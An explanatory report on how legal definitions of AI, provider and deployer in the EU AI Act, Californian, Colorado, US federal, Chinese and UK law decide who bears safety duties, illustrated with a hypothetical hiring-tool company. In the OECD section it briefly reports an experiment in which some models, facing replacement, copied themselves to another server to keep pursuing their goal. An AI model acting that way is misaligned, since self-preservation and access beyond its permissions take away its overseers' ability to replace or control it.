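# How legal definitions of artificial intelligence decide who bears safety duties

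## How a legal definition decides who must act

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the people who make, sell or use it. For example, a company may have to test a product before selling it, or tell a job applicant that software was used in the decision. These laws usually open with definitions that determine which products and companies the rest of the text covers. The first comprehensive AI law was the AI Act of 2024, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended. California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53, a law on the most powerful models. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's earlier AI statute with a law on automated decisions.

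In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators, Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out that a law's definitions of companion terms such as "developer" and "deployer" often matter just as much as its definition of AI.

### Models, training and compute

An AI model is the trained part of a product. In current practice it consists of an architecture (the layout of a neural network) and its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. An AI system is the working product, which combines the model with the software around it, including at least an interface that takes in requests and returns results. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose roughly this division. They reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found them unclear on the boundary between model and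 system.

A training program sets a network's weights by feeding it examples, measuring how far each output falls from the desired one, and shifting the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the outputs are good enough. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI legislation, applies the term "frontier model" only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, while ten thousand working together would need just under four months. Experts disagree on whether training compute is a good measure of danger.

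Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, to adapt its weights to a particular job. In distillation, an engineer collects a large model's answers to many questions and trains a separate, smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model can gain much of the large model's skill with far less compute.

An agent is a system in which a model works toward a given goal in a loop. The model picks a step, uses a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and picks the next step, with little human direction.

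### Five questions before a duty

A lawyer who wants to know whether a company owes anything under one of these laws has five questions to work through:

1. Coverage: is the thing an AI system, a model or a decision tool within the meaning of the law?
2. Category: does it fall in a class that the law singles out, such as "high-risk" or "frontier"?
3. Role: is the company a provider, a developer, a deployer or none of these?
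4. Trigger: has the event happened that sets the duty off, such as a sale, a deployment or use inside the company?
5. Duty: what must the company then do, and from what date?

If the chain breaks at any point before the last, the company owes nothing under that law, though another law may still catch it.

Dunmore, a hypothetical company with an office in Dublin, licenses a general-purpose language model from a large American supplier. It adds software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, then sells the product under its own name to a supermarket chain in Spain.

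The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. This wording, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, closely follows a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The 2026 amendments left it unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. Dunmore's tool easily meets the definition because it takes in CVs and produces a ranking.

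The system's category is harder to determine because it depends on what the tool is for. An annex to the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and one entry covers systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons". The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a tool that lists the top five candidates for recruiters. It counts as high-risk even though the recruiters are free to ignore the list. If Dunmore had sold software that only schedules interviews, it could have used an exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The entry does not cover software that helps applicants polish their own CVs, because the employer has no control over it.

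Dunmore is the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system in its own business. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps the Act's six roles, which also include importers and distributors. The American supplier is a provider too, but of a general-purpose model, so separate rules apply to it. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates systems according to risk and general-purpose models according to capability.

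Dunmore takes on a provider's duties when it first supplies the tool on the EU market in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Until then it can build and test the tool in its own offices without those duties, because the Act exempts development work before a product reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a trial run on live applicants would need a separate assessment.

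Dunmore faces a heavy set of duties, though none of them binds it yet. It will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, according to the summary in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* by AFME, a trade body for financial firms. It will also have to run a quality management system and, before sale, put the tool through a conformity assessment, a formal check against those requirements. The 2026 amendments moved the start date for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

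### Changing one definition

If "provider" meant whoever trained the model inside the system, the conformity assessment would pass from Dunmore to the American supplier, even though the facts about Dunmore stayed the same. That rule has some merit, since the supplier knows most about what went into the model. But the supplier has never seen the job adverts or the applicants, and it cannot tell whether the ranking works for warehouse staff in Seville.

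Colorado's actual definition of a "developer" includes a company that makes a component and markets or designs it for use in a covered decision tool. But if Dunmore builds the supplier's model into such a tool without the supplier's actual knowledge, the supplier is not a developer.

Suppose the supermarket chain builds the ranking tool itself and uses it only on its own applicants. The chain is still a provider under the AI Act, even though it sells nothing, because the Act defines "putting into service" to include supply "for own use". Deleting those three words would remove the chain's duties as a provider, but the tool would still rank its applicants in the same way.

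Colorado's legislature defined "developer" to exclude a business that develops a tool for internal purposes and does not make it available to anyone else for use in important decisions. A Denver supermarket that built a hiring tool only for itself would therefore not have a developer's duties, which are mostly to give documents to other companies. It would still be a deployer, so it would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool, send those it rejects an explanation within 30 days, and offer them a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

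Sometimes the outcome depends on a definition that a company fills in for itself. Under the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An employer might rank applicants with an ordinary chatbot instead of Dunmore. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user determines the specific use, and so may take on a provider's obligations if that use is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place more of the responsibility on the chatbot's maker. If the maker presents its product as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the product itself as high-risk. A single line in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid this if the marketing contradicted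 it. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts even in final form, but on this reading the way a product is marketed can shift a legal duty from one company to another.

### Judging breadth over the whole chain

Lawyers call a definition over-inclusive if it covers things the law has no reason to regulate and under-inclusive if it leaves out things the law does have reason to regulate, and the same definition can be both.

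Colorado's law shows how drafters deal with a definition that is too broad. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Read literally, that includes the pocket calculator a loan officer uses to add up an applicant's income. The Colorado General Assembly therefore listed 14 exceptions, including calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls. Spreadsheets are on the list too, but only if they need human analysis and use no machine learning.

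Most of the narrowing comes after the definition of AI, and California's law is the clearest case. Its definition of an "artificial intelligence model" is about as wide as the EU's definition of a system, and an email spam filter probably meets it. But the filter's maker has no duties under the law, because these apply only to frontier models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks and trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to a developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trained an equally powerful model would have to publish a short report at release and report serious incidents, but it would not need a plan.

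Critics who say the California law defines AI too broadly are objecting to a definition that, by itself, imposes no duties on anyone. The legislature seems to have recognized that other definitions matter more. It ordered a yearly review of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of the broad definition at the start. It also conceded in the act's opening findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation. To spare smaller firms, it accepted a law that may cover too few developers.

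When Colorado rewrote its artificial intelligence law in 2026, it replaced the term "high-risk artificial intelligence systems" with "automated decision-making technology", which covers a broader range of technologies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The same act removed several duties. Businesses no longer have to report known risks of discrimination to the state's attorney general, carry out impact assessments or maintain a risk management policy, according to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm. A company that both versions cover therefore has a lighter burden in these respects, although the definitions alone would suggest that Colorado had tightened its law.

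The AI Act also starts broad and then narrows. Its list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and a small difference in what a system does can decide whether it is included. The list covers systems that rate the creditworthiness of individuals, but not those that rate only companies, from their balance sheets, even if the software is otherwise identical.

### Five hard cases

Dunmore's position was fairly clear at every step. Five other cases are harder, and they put pressure on different parts of the chain.

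- A logistic-regression credit score, which multiplies a few facts about a borrower by fitted numbers and converts the sum into a probability of default, raises the question of coverage, because the method is far older than modern AI and still helps decide who gets a loan.
- A hiring tool built on a general chatbot raises category and role together, because the chatbot's maker, the company that adapts it and the employer each have some say in what it is for.
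- An agent assembled from two companies' models has no single maker, and although the European Commission would classify the linked parts as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, somebody must still be its provider.
- A small distilled copy of a frontier model may keep dangerous abilities while its own training stays far below the compute threshold, a gap that Miranda Bogen notes in California's definition in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues.
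- A frontier model used only inside its maker never reaches a customer, so any duty that waits for a sale or a deployment never begins, whatever the model does in the meantime.

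## How countries and international bodies define AI

Lawmakers seldom write a definition of AI from scratch. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nicholas Garcia traces almost every definition in existing or proposed law to one of four texts, and notes that drafters often copy the wording unchanged into laws with quite different aims. Two of these texts, a 2018 US defence statute and an OECD recommendation, define AI itself. The other two define automated decision systems and general-purpose models.

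China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, apply to those who offer it as a service to the public. The United Kingdom has no general legal definition of AI.

### The OECD's "AI system"

The OECD adopted its first definition of AI in May 2019, in a non-binding recommendation on AI policy. Its member countries approved a revised definition in November 2023. In an explanatory memorandum the following March, the OECD (2024) said the goal was to set out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the recommendation.

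| Element | 2019 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What it runs on | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | "can" make outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" outputs |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
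| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | absent | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" |

The term "machine-based" excludes very little. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of laws and policies, Weitzel found none that defines "machine" and noted that the word ordinarily covers ramps and levers.

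The 2019 wording on objectives fits a route planner well, because a person types in the destination. It fits a chatbot less well, because much of its aim comes from patterns in its training data that nobody wrote down as a goal. The OECD's memorandum treats these as implicit objectives, along with the aims behind hand-written rules. For example, a driving program's rule to stop at red lights serves the aim of avoiding accidents, even if its code never mentions them. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, writing in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, still finds the phrase "implicit objectives" baffling. It might refer to the steps a system sets itself towards a goal, as when a robot told to make a sandwich first fetches the bread. She also objects that the revision removed the only mention of the people who build these systems.

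Weitzel argues that both versions leave out the systems that most need regulating. A system that has escaped human control and pursues its own ends no longer has human-defined objectives, and he reads "implicit objective" as meaning only an objective implied by an explicit one. He prefers the wording of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "a given set of objectives", which doesn't specify who set them.

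This argument has two weaknesses. First, the 2019 text covers any system that "can" work toward human-defined objectives, and a system that misbehaves still has that ability. Second, the text would have covered the models in Weitzel's own example. In the experiment he describes, researchers instructed models to put public transport first, then let them find a memo announcing their replacement. Some copied themselves to another server to keep pursuing that goal, which humans had defined.

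The verb "infers" causes more trouble. In machine learning, inference means running a trained model on new input to produce an output, while in everyday English it means reasoning to a conclusion. Mitchell complains that the definition blurs the two. She thinks it excludes systems that have long been called AI but do not use machine learning, such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yet in her view it includes traditional weather forecasting, which runs sensor readings through the equations of physics. Elsewhere in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Rumman Chowdhury reads nearly identical wording in Colorado's 2024 statute as covering rule-based, statistical and machine-learning systems. Weitzel thinks the verb excludes nothing, since even a chart that converts cups to litres derives new information from old. A company with a rule-based product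 would struggle to get a confident answer from its lawyers about whether the definition covers it.

The revision also widened the list of outputs. The 2019 text named only predictions, recommendations and decisions. The 2023 text adds "content" and puts "such as" before the list, so other kinds of output count too. The addition may not have been needed to cover chatbots. Nathan Walker, another contributor to the handbook, notes that one can read the older wording to cover generative AI, because generation relies on prediction. A language model writes a sentence by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

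The text mentions autonomy and adaptiveness but sets no minimum for either. Weitzel illustrates how little autonomy could qualify with a user who opens a full-screen photo of a dog. The computer sets more than two million pixels without the user supervising any of them. He would require "substantial" autonomy, or have each law name the decision it regulates, such as dismissing an employee. The lack of a minimum is useful for adaptiveness. Many language models keep the same weights after release, so a definition that required learning after deployment would exclude some of the most capable systems.

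Both versions have spread widely. Weitzel finds the 2019 wording on objectives in documents from Australia, Chile, Peru and the Biden White House. The EU's AI Act uses the 2023 text with small changes, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a September 2024 treaty, copies it almost word for word. Texas has adopted the core of the 2023 text without the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. Colorado did the same in 2024 but later rewrote its law. California uses similar words to define an AI "model" instead of a system.

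Lists of adopters need careful reading. The handbook by Cavello and colleagues lists the EU's AI Act as using the 2019 text, but the enacted wording follows the revision. The handbook also lists a British white paper that deliberately avoids a rigid definition.

### When binding law borrows the text

The OECD states in its memorandum that the definition intentionally leaves aside liability and responsibility for harm, and does not prejudge what individual jurisdictions decide about them. That is reasonable in a recommendation that no authority enforces. But the definition only describes AI systems, so a legislature that copies it into a statute must still decide who is responsible for them.

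For a product like Dunmore's hiring tool, the EU decides who bears safety duties through its definitions of "provider" and "deployer", while Colorado uses a different pair of definitions. Two legislatures can therefore use identical definitions of AI and still assign the same duties to different companies.

The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty that binds states, so it generally creates duties for a company only once a state has passed or applied a law of its own.

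The borrowed text also doesn't define where a "system" begins and ends. Weitzel found no definition of the word in any law or policy he reviewed. He imagines an app that hires outdoor workers and uses a separate weather app to estimate how many it needs each day. If the two form one system, the weather company might be subject to the EU's rules for high-risk hiring tools, even if it didn't know the hiring app existed. Ordinary software has many such links. A programmer can add Bluetooth to a program with a single command that imports 924 lines of a stranger's code, which in turn imports seven other packages.

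Weitzel suggests that courts could ask whether the programs were meant to work together, whether each serves other purposes, and whether they share an owner. He probably overstates the danger to the weather company, because under the AI Act the main duties fall on the provider, which here is the hiring company. The harder problem is evidence, because the hiring company would have to document and test a combination that includes parts it neither wrote nor controls.

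### US federal law and the comparison with people

US federal law has two main definitions of AI, and only one of them compares machines with people. It is section 238(g) of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. Its list of what AI "includes" has five items, and a system needs to fit only one:

- a system that works in unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or that improves by learning from data
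- a system that solves tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action"
- a system "designed to think or act like a human"
- a set of techniques, such as machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task"
- a system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals.

Congress wrote the list for the Department of Defense, which needed a common term for planning and budgeting. In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Mark Dalton explains that the list's breadth helped the department track AI spending across very different programmes. But it also let officials and suppliers relabel conventional software as AI to win funding or prestige. The list sets no threshold for "significant" oversight or for how closely a technique must approximate a cognitive task, and courts have done little to interpret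 it.

Likeness to people is a poor guide to how much a system can do. Weitzel gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that played a therapist. It looked for keywords and followed fixed rules, so it answered a sentence containing "mother" with "Tell me more about your family". Its script fitted on a page and a half, yet it convinced many users that it was intelligent. ELIZA would probably qualify under section 238(g) as a system designed to act like a human.

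A definition can also make the opposite mistake and miss a powerful system because its abilities don't resemble human ones. Section 238(g) largely avoids this, since any system that learns from data qualifies under the first item. Definitions based only on likeness to humans are more likely to miss such systems. For example, a guide from the United Arab Emirates describes machines that "comprehend, learn, act, and sense like a human", and Hong Kong's data protection framework refers to technologies that "mimic human intelligence".

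The standard for human-like intelligence also changes over time. In 1958 the computer scientist Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. After losing to one, Garry Kasparov called it as intelligent as an alarm clock. A judge who had to decide what counts as "human-like cognition" would face the same problem.

The second federal definition, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. Congress took the OECD's 2019 sentence and added another describing how AI systems use inputs to "perceive real and virtual environments", turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options. Walker, who wrote the handbook's entry on this statute, credits it with removing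 the comparisons with people.

If the three steps in the added sentence are requirements and not just a description, the federal text is much narrower than the OECD's. For example, a program that checks benefit claims using rules officials wrote by hand builds no model, so it probably falls outside section 9401(3). But a lawyer could at least argue that section 238(g) covers it because it solves a task requiring human-like cognition.

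Both definitions were still in force in March 2026, and federal bodies do not use them consistently. According to Walker, Presidents Biden and Trump put the 2021 wording into six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. A 2022 statute on the government's own use of AI and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office refer to the 2018 list instead, which Walker considers an error. He wants Congress to replace the 2021 text as well, because it does not mention generated content or learning after deployment and it assumes that people define every objective.

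The confusion has had limited consequences for private companies so far, because these two statutes mainly organise the government's own work. But Walker reports that several states have passed AI laws with definitions in this style. Under such laws, a phrase that Congress chose for coordinating agencies can determine whether a business has broken the law.

### China's test of service to the public

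China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video and other content for the public in China. Whether a service is covered therefore depends much more on who receives its output than on its technical design.

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules that mentioned both the research and development of generative products and their use, so a laboratory that had released nothing could not be sure it was exempt. The final text, as quoted by Weitzel, expressly exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop and apply the technology but "do not provide generative artificial intelligence services to the domestic public".

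The measures clearly do not apply to a laboratory while it trains and tests a model, or to a Chinese company that serves only users abroad. A bank in Shanghai can also have a model summarise its internal files without coming under the measures, but it would come under them if it offered its customers a chatbot built on the same model. It is less clear whether the measures would apply to a company like Dunmore. If its software wrote summaries of job applicants, only recruiters would read them, and the scope clause does not settle whether business customers are part of "the public".

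This boundary suits a law about what people read and watch, but it suits one about dangerous capabilities less well, because the measures would not cover even the most powerful model in the country while its maker kept it in-house. Other Chinese laws might still apply to it.

Weitzel lists the measures among the documents that do not define AI, along with two earlier sets of Chinese rules. The earlier rules cover recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes and similar media. By August 2023 China had regulated three types of online service without defining AI in general.

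### The UK's decision not to define AI

In a 2023 white paper quoted by Weitzel, the British government identified two characteristics of AI that cause difficulties for regulators. Adaptivity makes it hard to explain why a system produced a given result, and autonomy makes it hard to assign responsibility for it. The government saw no need for "rigid legal definitions", because it was not creating blanket rules for specific technologies, but it kept open the option of changing its approach later.

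This position is coherent because a legal definition marks where a duty begins, and a country with no AI-specific duties doesn't need one. If Dunmore sold its hiring tool to a British supermarket, the law on discrimination and data protection would apply whatever technology the tool used. Similarly, British guidance on auditing AI is meant for anyone who uses statistical models to make predictions about people, whether or not they call the models AI. New Zealand's charter on government algorithms also leaves "algorithm" undefined and calls for signatories to focus on the algorithms most likely to do serious harm.

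The drawback is that no one in Britain has a duty simply because they have built a very capable model. Parliament had still not passed a general AI act by December 2026.

Individual members of the House of Lords have proposed their own definitions of AI. *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) criticises a 2023 bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond for relying on "cognitive abilities", which leaves much to opinion. A later bill on decisions by public authorities was more practical. It covered algorithmic tools in general but excluded systems that only carry out calculations a person could do by hand and fully understand.

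### What the survey of 100 documents found

Weitzel collected 100 policy documents from 62 countries and international bodies. He found them through news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and searches for particular countries, and does not claim the collection is complete. He then coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped words that express similar ideas, such as "learning" and "adapting".

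| Feature of the document | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| AI as a "system" | 48 |
| A stated base, such as a machine or software | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Generating outputs | 42 |
| Likeness to humans | 36 |
| Objectives or goals | 33 |
| No definition | 32 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| Particular techniques, such as neural networks | 17 |

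Of the 68 documents that define AI, about four in five mention autonomy or decision-making, just over half compare AI with people, and they often do both. The only two elements Weitzel found to be negatively correlated were likeness to humans and the generation of outputs. This suggests that drafters who focus on how a machine thinks pay less attention to what it does.

The numbers show which ideas drafters use, but they are a weaker guide to what the law requires, because non-binding national strategies and summit declarations count the same as statutes. For example, the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a 2023 summit on AI safety, contains no definition, and this has no legal effect on any company. Weitzel looked for policies that governments had enacted or adopted, but the sample includes a bill that California's governor vetoed and a proposal before the Turkish parliament.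 Fifteen of the entries come from the United States. The five-part list from the 2018 defence act appears twice in the appendix, once under its own name and once, wrongly, under section 9401(3).

Weitzel finds that a quarter of the jurisdictions define AI in a way that would include a sundial. Elsewhere in the article, the object is a dollar-store calculator, which is a rather different test. He does not list the jurisdictions, so readers cannot check the figure, but they can check his reasoning against the OECD's text.

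The argument for counting a sundial as AI is that it turns an input, the angle of the sun, into something new, the hour. It does this for a human purpose and without supervision, and the result influences the physical world when people act on it. Two words in the 2019 text count against this argument. The first is "machine", which is an odd name for an object with no moving parts. Weitzel's argument works better against "engineered system", the term in an Australian government paper, because a sundial's maker does apply scientific principles. The second word is "predictions". In ordinary speech the current time is not a prediction, but AI researchers use the word for an estimate of any unknown value, so the sundial might qualify in that sense.

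The 2023 text is harder to stretch to a sundial because it covers a system that infers "how to generate outputs", and Weitzel leaves out the words "how to". A sundial produces the hour, but the person who carved the lines on its face worked out how to produce it. The OECD's memorandum supports this reading because it extends the phrase to the stage when a model is built from data. A mercury thermometer and a cups-to-litres chart fall outside the definition for the same reason. Weitzel's claim is therefore arguable for some of the older definitions but weak for the 2023 text, which legislators now copy most.

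The same reading still covers plenty of simple technology. A logistic-regression credit score clearly qualifies because its coefficients come from data on past borrowers, and it is a better example of the definition's breadth than a sundial.

Weitzel mistakenly attributes to the EU's AI Act a sentence excluding systems that merely apply formulas. The sentence comes from the British bill on public authorities, and his own appendix prints it as part of that bill. He quotes it as a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, and thinks that without it the EU's definition would probably cover pocket calculators.

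### Whether a wide definition does harm

Drafters can reply that a wide definition at the start of a law does no damage if the categories that follow are narrow. The OECD makes this point in its memorandum. Its definition deliberately covers both simple and complex systems, and those who apply it in a particular context may need further criteria to narrow it. Weitzel concedes part of this, accepting that a loose notion of "system" is unlikely to matter under the AI Act unless one of the systems involved is high-risk.

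A good reason to start with a broad definition of AI is that later provisions can narrow a law's coverage, as Colorado's list of exceptions does, but cannot easily restore what the definition left out.

Bezerra and colleagues take the opposite view and judge definitions on their own, against six conditions. A definition should be neutral between technologies, technically unambiguous and objective. It should also include every AI technique, exclude other software, and exclude work from fields such as mathematics and engineering. They tested proposals from the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Brazil against a set of examples, and none reached the score they consider appropriate for regulation. They found that the wording of all four was broad enough to cover work unrelated to AI, although later revisions in the EU and Brazil reduced the problem.

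The result depends on the assumption that a law should draw the boundary of AI where the academic field does, which is clearly wrong for some laws. The American proposal in the study, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, is about automated decisions and their effects on people. Its drafters chose a definition that would cover such decisions whatever the technique, so they included ordinary software deliberately.

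The drafters' reply fails for some rules, because they apply to every AI system rather than to a narrower category. The AI Act bans certain practices outright, including most uses of AI to read employees' emotions at work. An employer whose emotion-reading software follows simple hand-written rules cannot avoid the ban by showing that the software is not "high-risk". Whether the ban applies may depend entirely on whether the software counts as an AI system.

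Uncertainty also costs money, because a small company has to pay a lawyer even to learn that it has no legal duties. Weitzel goes further and suggests that vague definitions are driving investors and products away from Europe, but his evidence is thin. He cites private investment in European AI, which levelled off in 2021, three years before the AI Act became law. He also cites Apple's decision in 2024 to hold back some AI features, but Apple blamed a different EU law, on competition in digital markets.

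His practical advice is more persuasive. He argues that no definition will fit perfectly, so legislators should decide in each field whether they would rather cover too much or too little. He would accept a definition that is too broad for autonomous weapons, because the worst outcome is a developer designing a weapon to fall outside it. For telemarketing he would accept one that is too narrow, since a few extra sales calls do less harm than new costs for every app developer.

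In laws aimed at the most powerful systems, Weitzel would replace "inference" with a reference to machine learning, which all the leading models use. That would clearly exclude the sundial. It would also exclude programs that run on hand-written rules, which he considers a small loss because they are less capable. The loss would be larger in a law about hiring or welfare, because being wrongly turned down by a hand-written rule is no better than being wrongly turned down by a neural network.

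## What counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act

Apart from the rules for general-purpose models, nearly everything in the AI Act applies only to things that meet the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1). The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the first version of that definition in April 2021. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the elected European Parliament each rewrote it before they agreed on the final text. All three accepted that the Act should cover a neural network that screens job applicants, but they disagreed about how much older and simpler software it should also cover.

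### From a list of techniques to the capacity to infer

The Commission's 2021 definition covered software "developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could generate outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Boone (2023), in *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act*, reproduces the annex, which had three entries:

- machine learning, including deep learning
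- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that human specialists supply
- "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation methods".

The entry on statistics and search was the most contentious, because ordinary programs routinely use these methods. According to Trincado Castán's *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (2024), some critics concluded that virtually any computer program would fall under the Act. Intel, IBM and the trade group DigitalEurope told the Commission that the definition was too broad. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch thought it too narrow and wanted the law to cover automated decisions in general. Academics who also favored a broader law argued that software poses much the same risks whether or not it counts as AI, and some proposed renaming the law a "Software Act". Opponents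 of a broader law cited the cost of compliance, estimated at about €5,000 to €400,000, and said that sectors such as finance were already heavily regulated.

The Commission also wanted the power to update the annex by itself, adding techniques similar to those already listed, so that the law could keep up with the technology without a new act of Parliament and Council. Boone objects that companies would have had less legal certainty, and that the Commission could have changed the Act's reach without the debate a formal amendment requires. He wanted a definition that could be changed only through the legislative process. Although Parliament or the Council could have vetoed any update, the objection is strong because the EU treaties let legislators delegate only "non-essential" elements of a law, and the range of products a law covers is hard to describe as non-essential.

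In November 2022 the Council deleted the annex, including the statistical methods it listed. The Council's text covered a system with "elements of autonomy" that "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" through machine learning, through logic and encoded knowledge, or through both. The Council wanted to separate AI from "more classical software systems" and added a recital excluding systems that use rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission would have kept a smaller power, to specify the technical details of the two remaining approaches.

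Parliament's version, adopted in June 2023, named no techniques. It followed the OECD's wording because Parliament wanted a definition that other countries would also accept. It defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy" and able to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The definition no longer included the verb "infers", so autonomy was almost the only thing in the text that separated AI from other software.

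The final text of 2024 combines the two approaches. It keeps Parliament's opening words but requires that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as the OECD's newly revised definition did. It restores "content" to the list of outputs and adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Machine learning and knowledge-based approaches now appear only in recital 12, as techniques that make inference possible. Recital 12 also contains the Council's sentence about rules written solely by people. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not have the force of its articles.

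When the legislators removed the list, they also removed the Commission's power to amend it. They instead told the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the definition.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, days after the definition and the Act's first bans began to apply, and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

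The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the Act's definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers even biological computers. A system is autonomous enough even if a person types in the input, as long as it produces the output by itself. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition says only that a system "may" exhibit it. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends almost entirely on inference, which the Commission ties mainly to how people build the system. Systems built with machine learning or a knowledge-based approach normally qualify.

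The Commission's examples include these:

| Inside the definition | Outside the definition |
|---|---|
| A spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled | A database search for everyone who bought a product last month |
| An early expert system that diagnoses illness using doctors' knowledge | A chess program that looks ahead and rates positions with a preset formula |
| A model that predicts energy use from meters, weather and habits | A forecast that tomorrow will match last week's average temperature |
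| A fraud detector that learns from labelled transactions | Linear or logistic regression, at least in some settings |

The chess example supports Mitchell's suspicion that such wording excludes Deep Blue. But it fits badly with another passage, which lists "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based approaches that do qualify. The Commission also treats expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI in one paragraph but mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" in another. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on a legal blog, found no obvious logic behind the examples. The post traces part of the confusion to recital 12, which includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge but excludes those that follow rules written only by people.

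The Act supports the inclusion of expert systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the package of amendments that came into force this July, contains a separate data rule for high-risk systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". Such a rule would be pointless if every AI system learned from data. The boundary between an expert system and an ordinary rule-based program remains unclear. For example, a benefits office might encode 300 eligibility rules and let the software chain them together to decide each claim, which resembles both an expert system and the automatic execution of human rules.

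The Commission also relies on two doubtful tests for excluding systems. It suggests that long-established use may show that a method is only "basic data processing". Age is a poor test because neural networks are old too. Trincado Castán dates the first attempt at one to 1958. The Commission also excludes systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match, though it concedes that they may technically use machine learning. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calls the reasoning on age "bizarre" and the appeal to performance an "excuse" in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

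The Commission says in its closing remarks that "exhaustive lists" of systems inside or outside the definition are impossible, so each company has to examine its own system's architecture and functions.

### Two lenders and one refused applicant

Credit scoring shows how much can depend on the Commission's treatment of regression. Suppose a lender in Lyon uses logistic regression to estimate whether an applicant will default. It looks at the share of income that goes on debt (d), missed payments in the past year (m) and years in the current job (y). From the records of past borrowers, it has fitted this formula:

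z = −3 + 3d + 0.8m − 0.1y

It then converts the score z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An applicant who spends half her income on debt, has missed one payment and has been in her job for three years scores −1, which gives a 27% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, so it turns her down.

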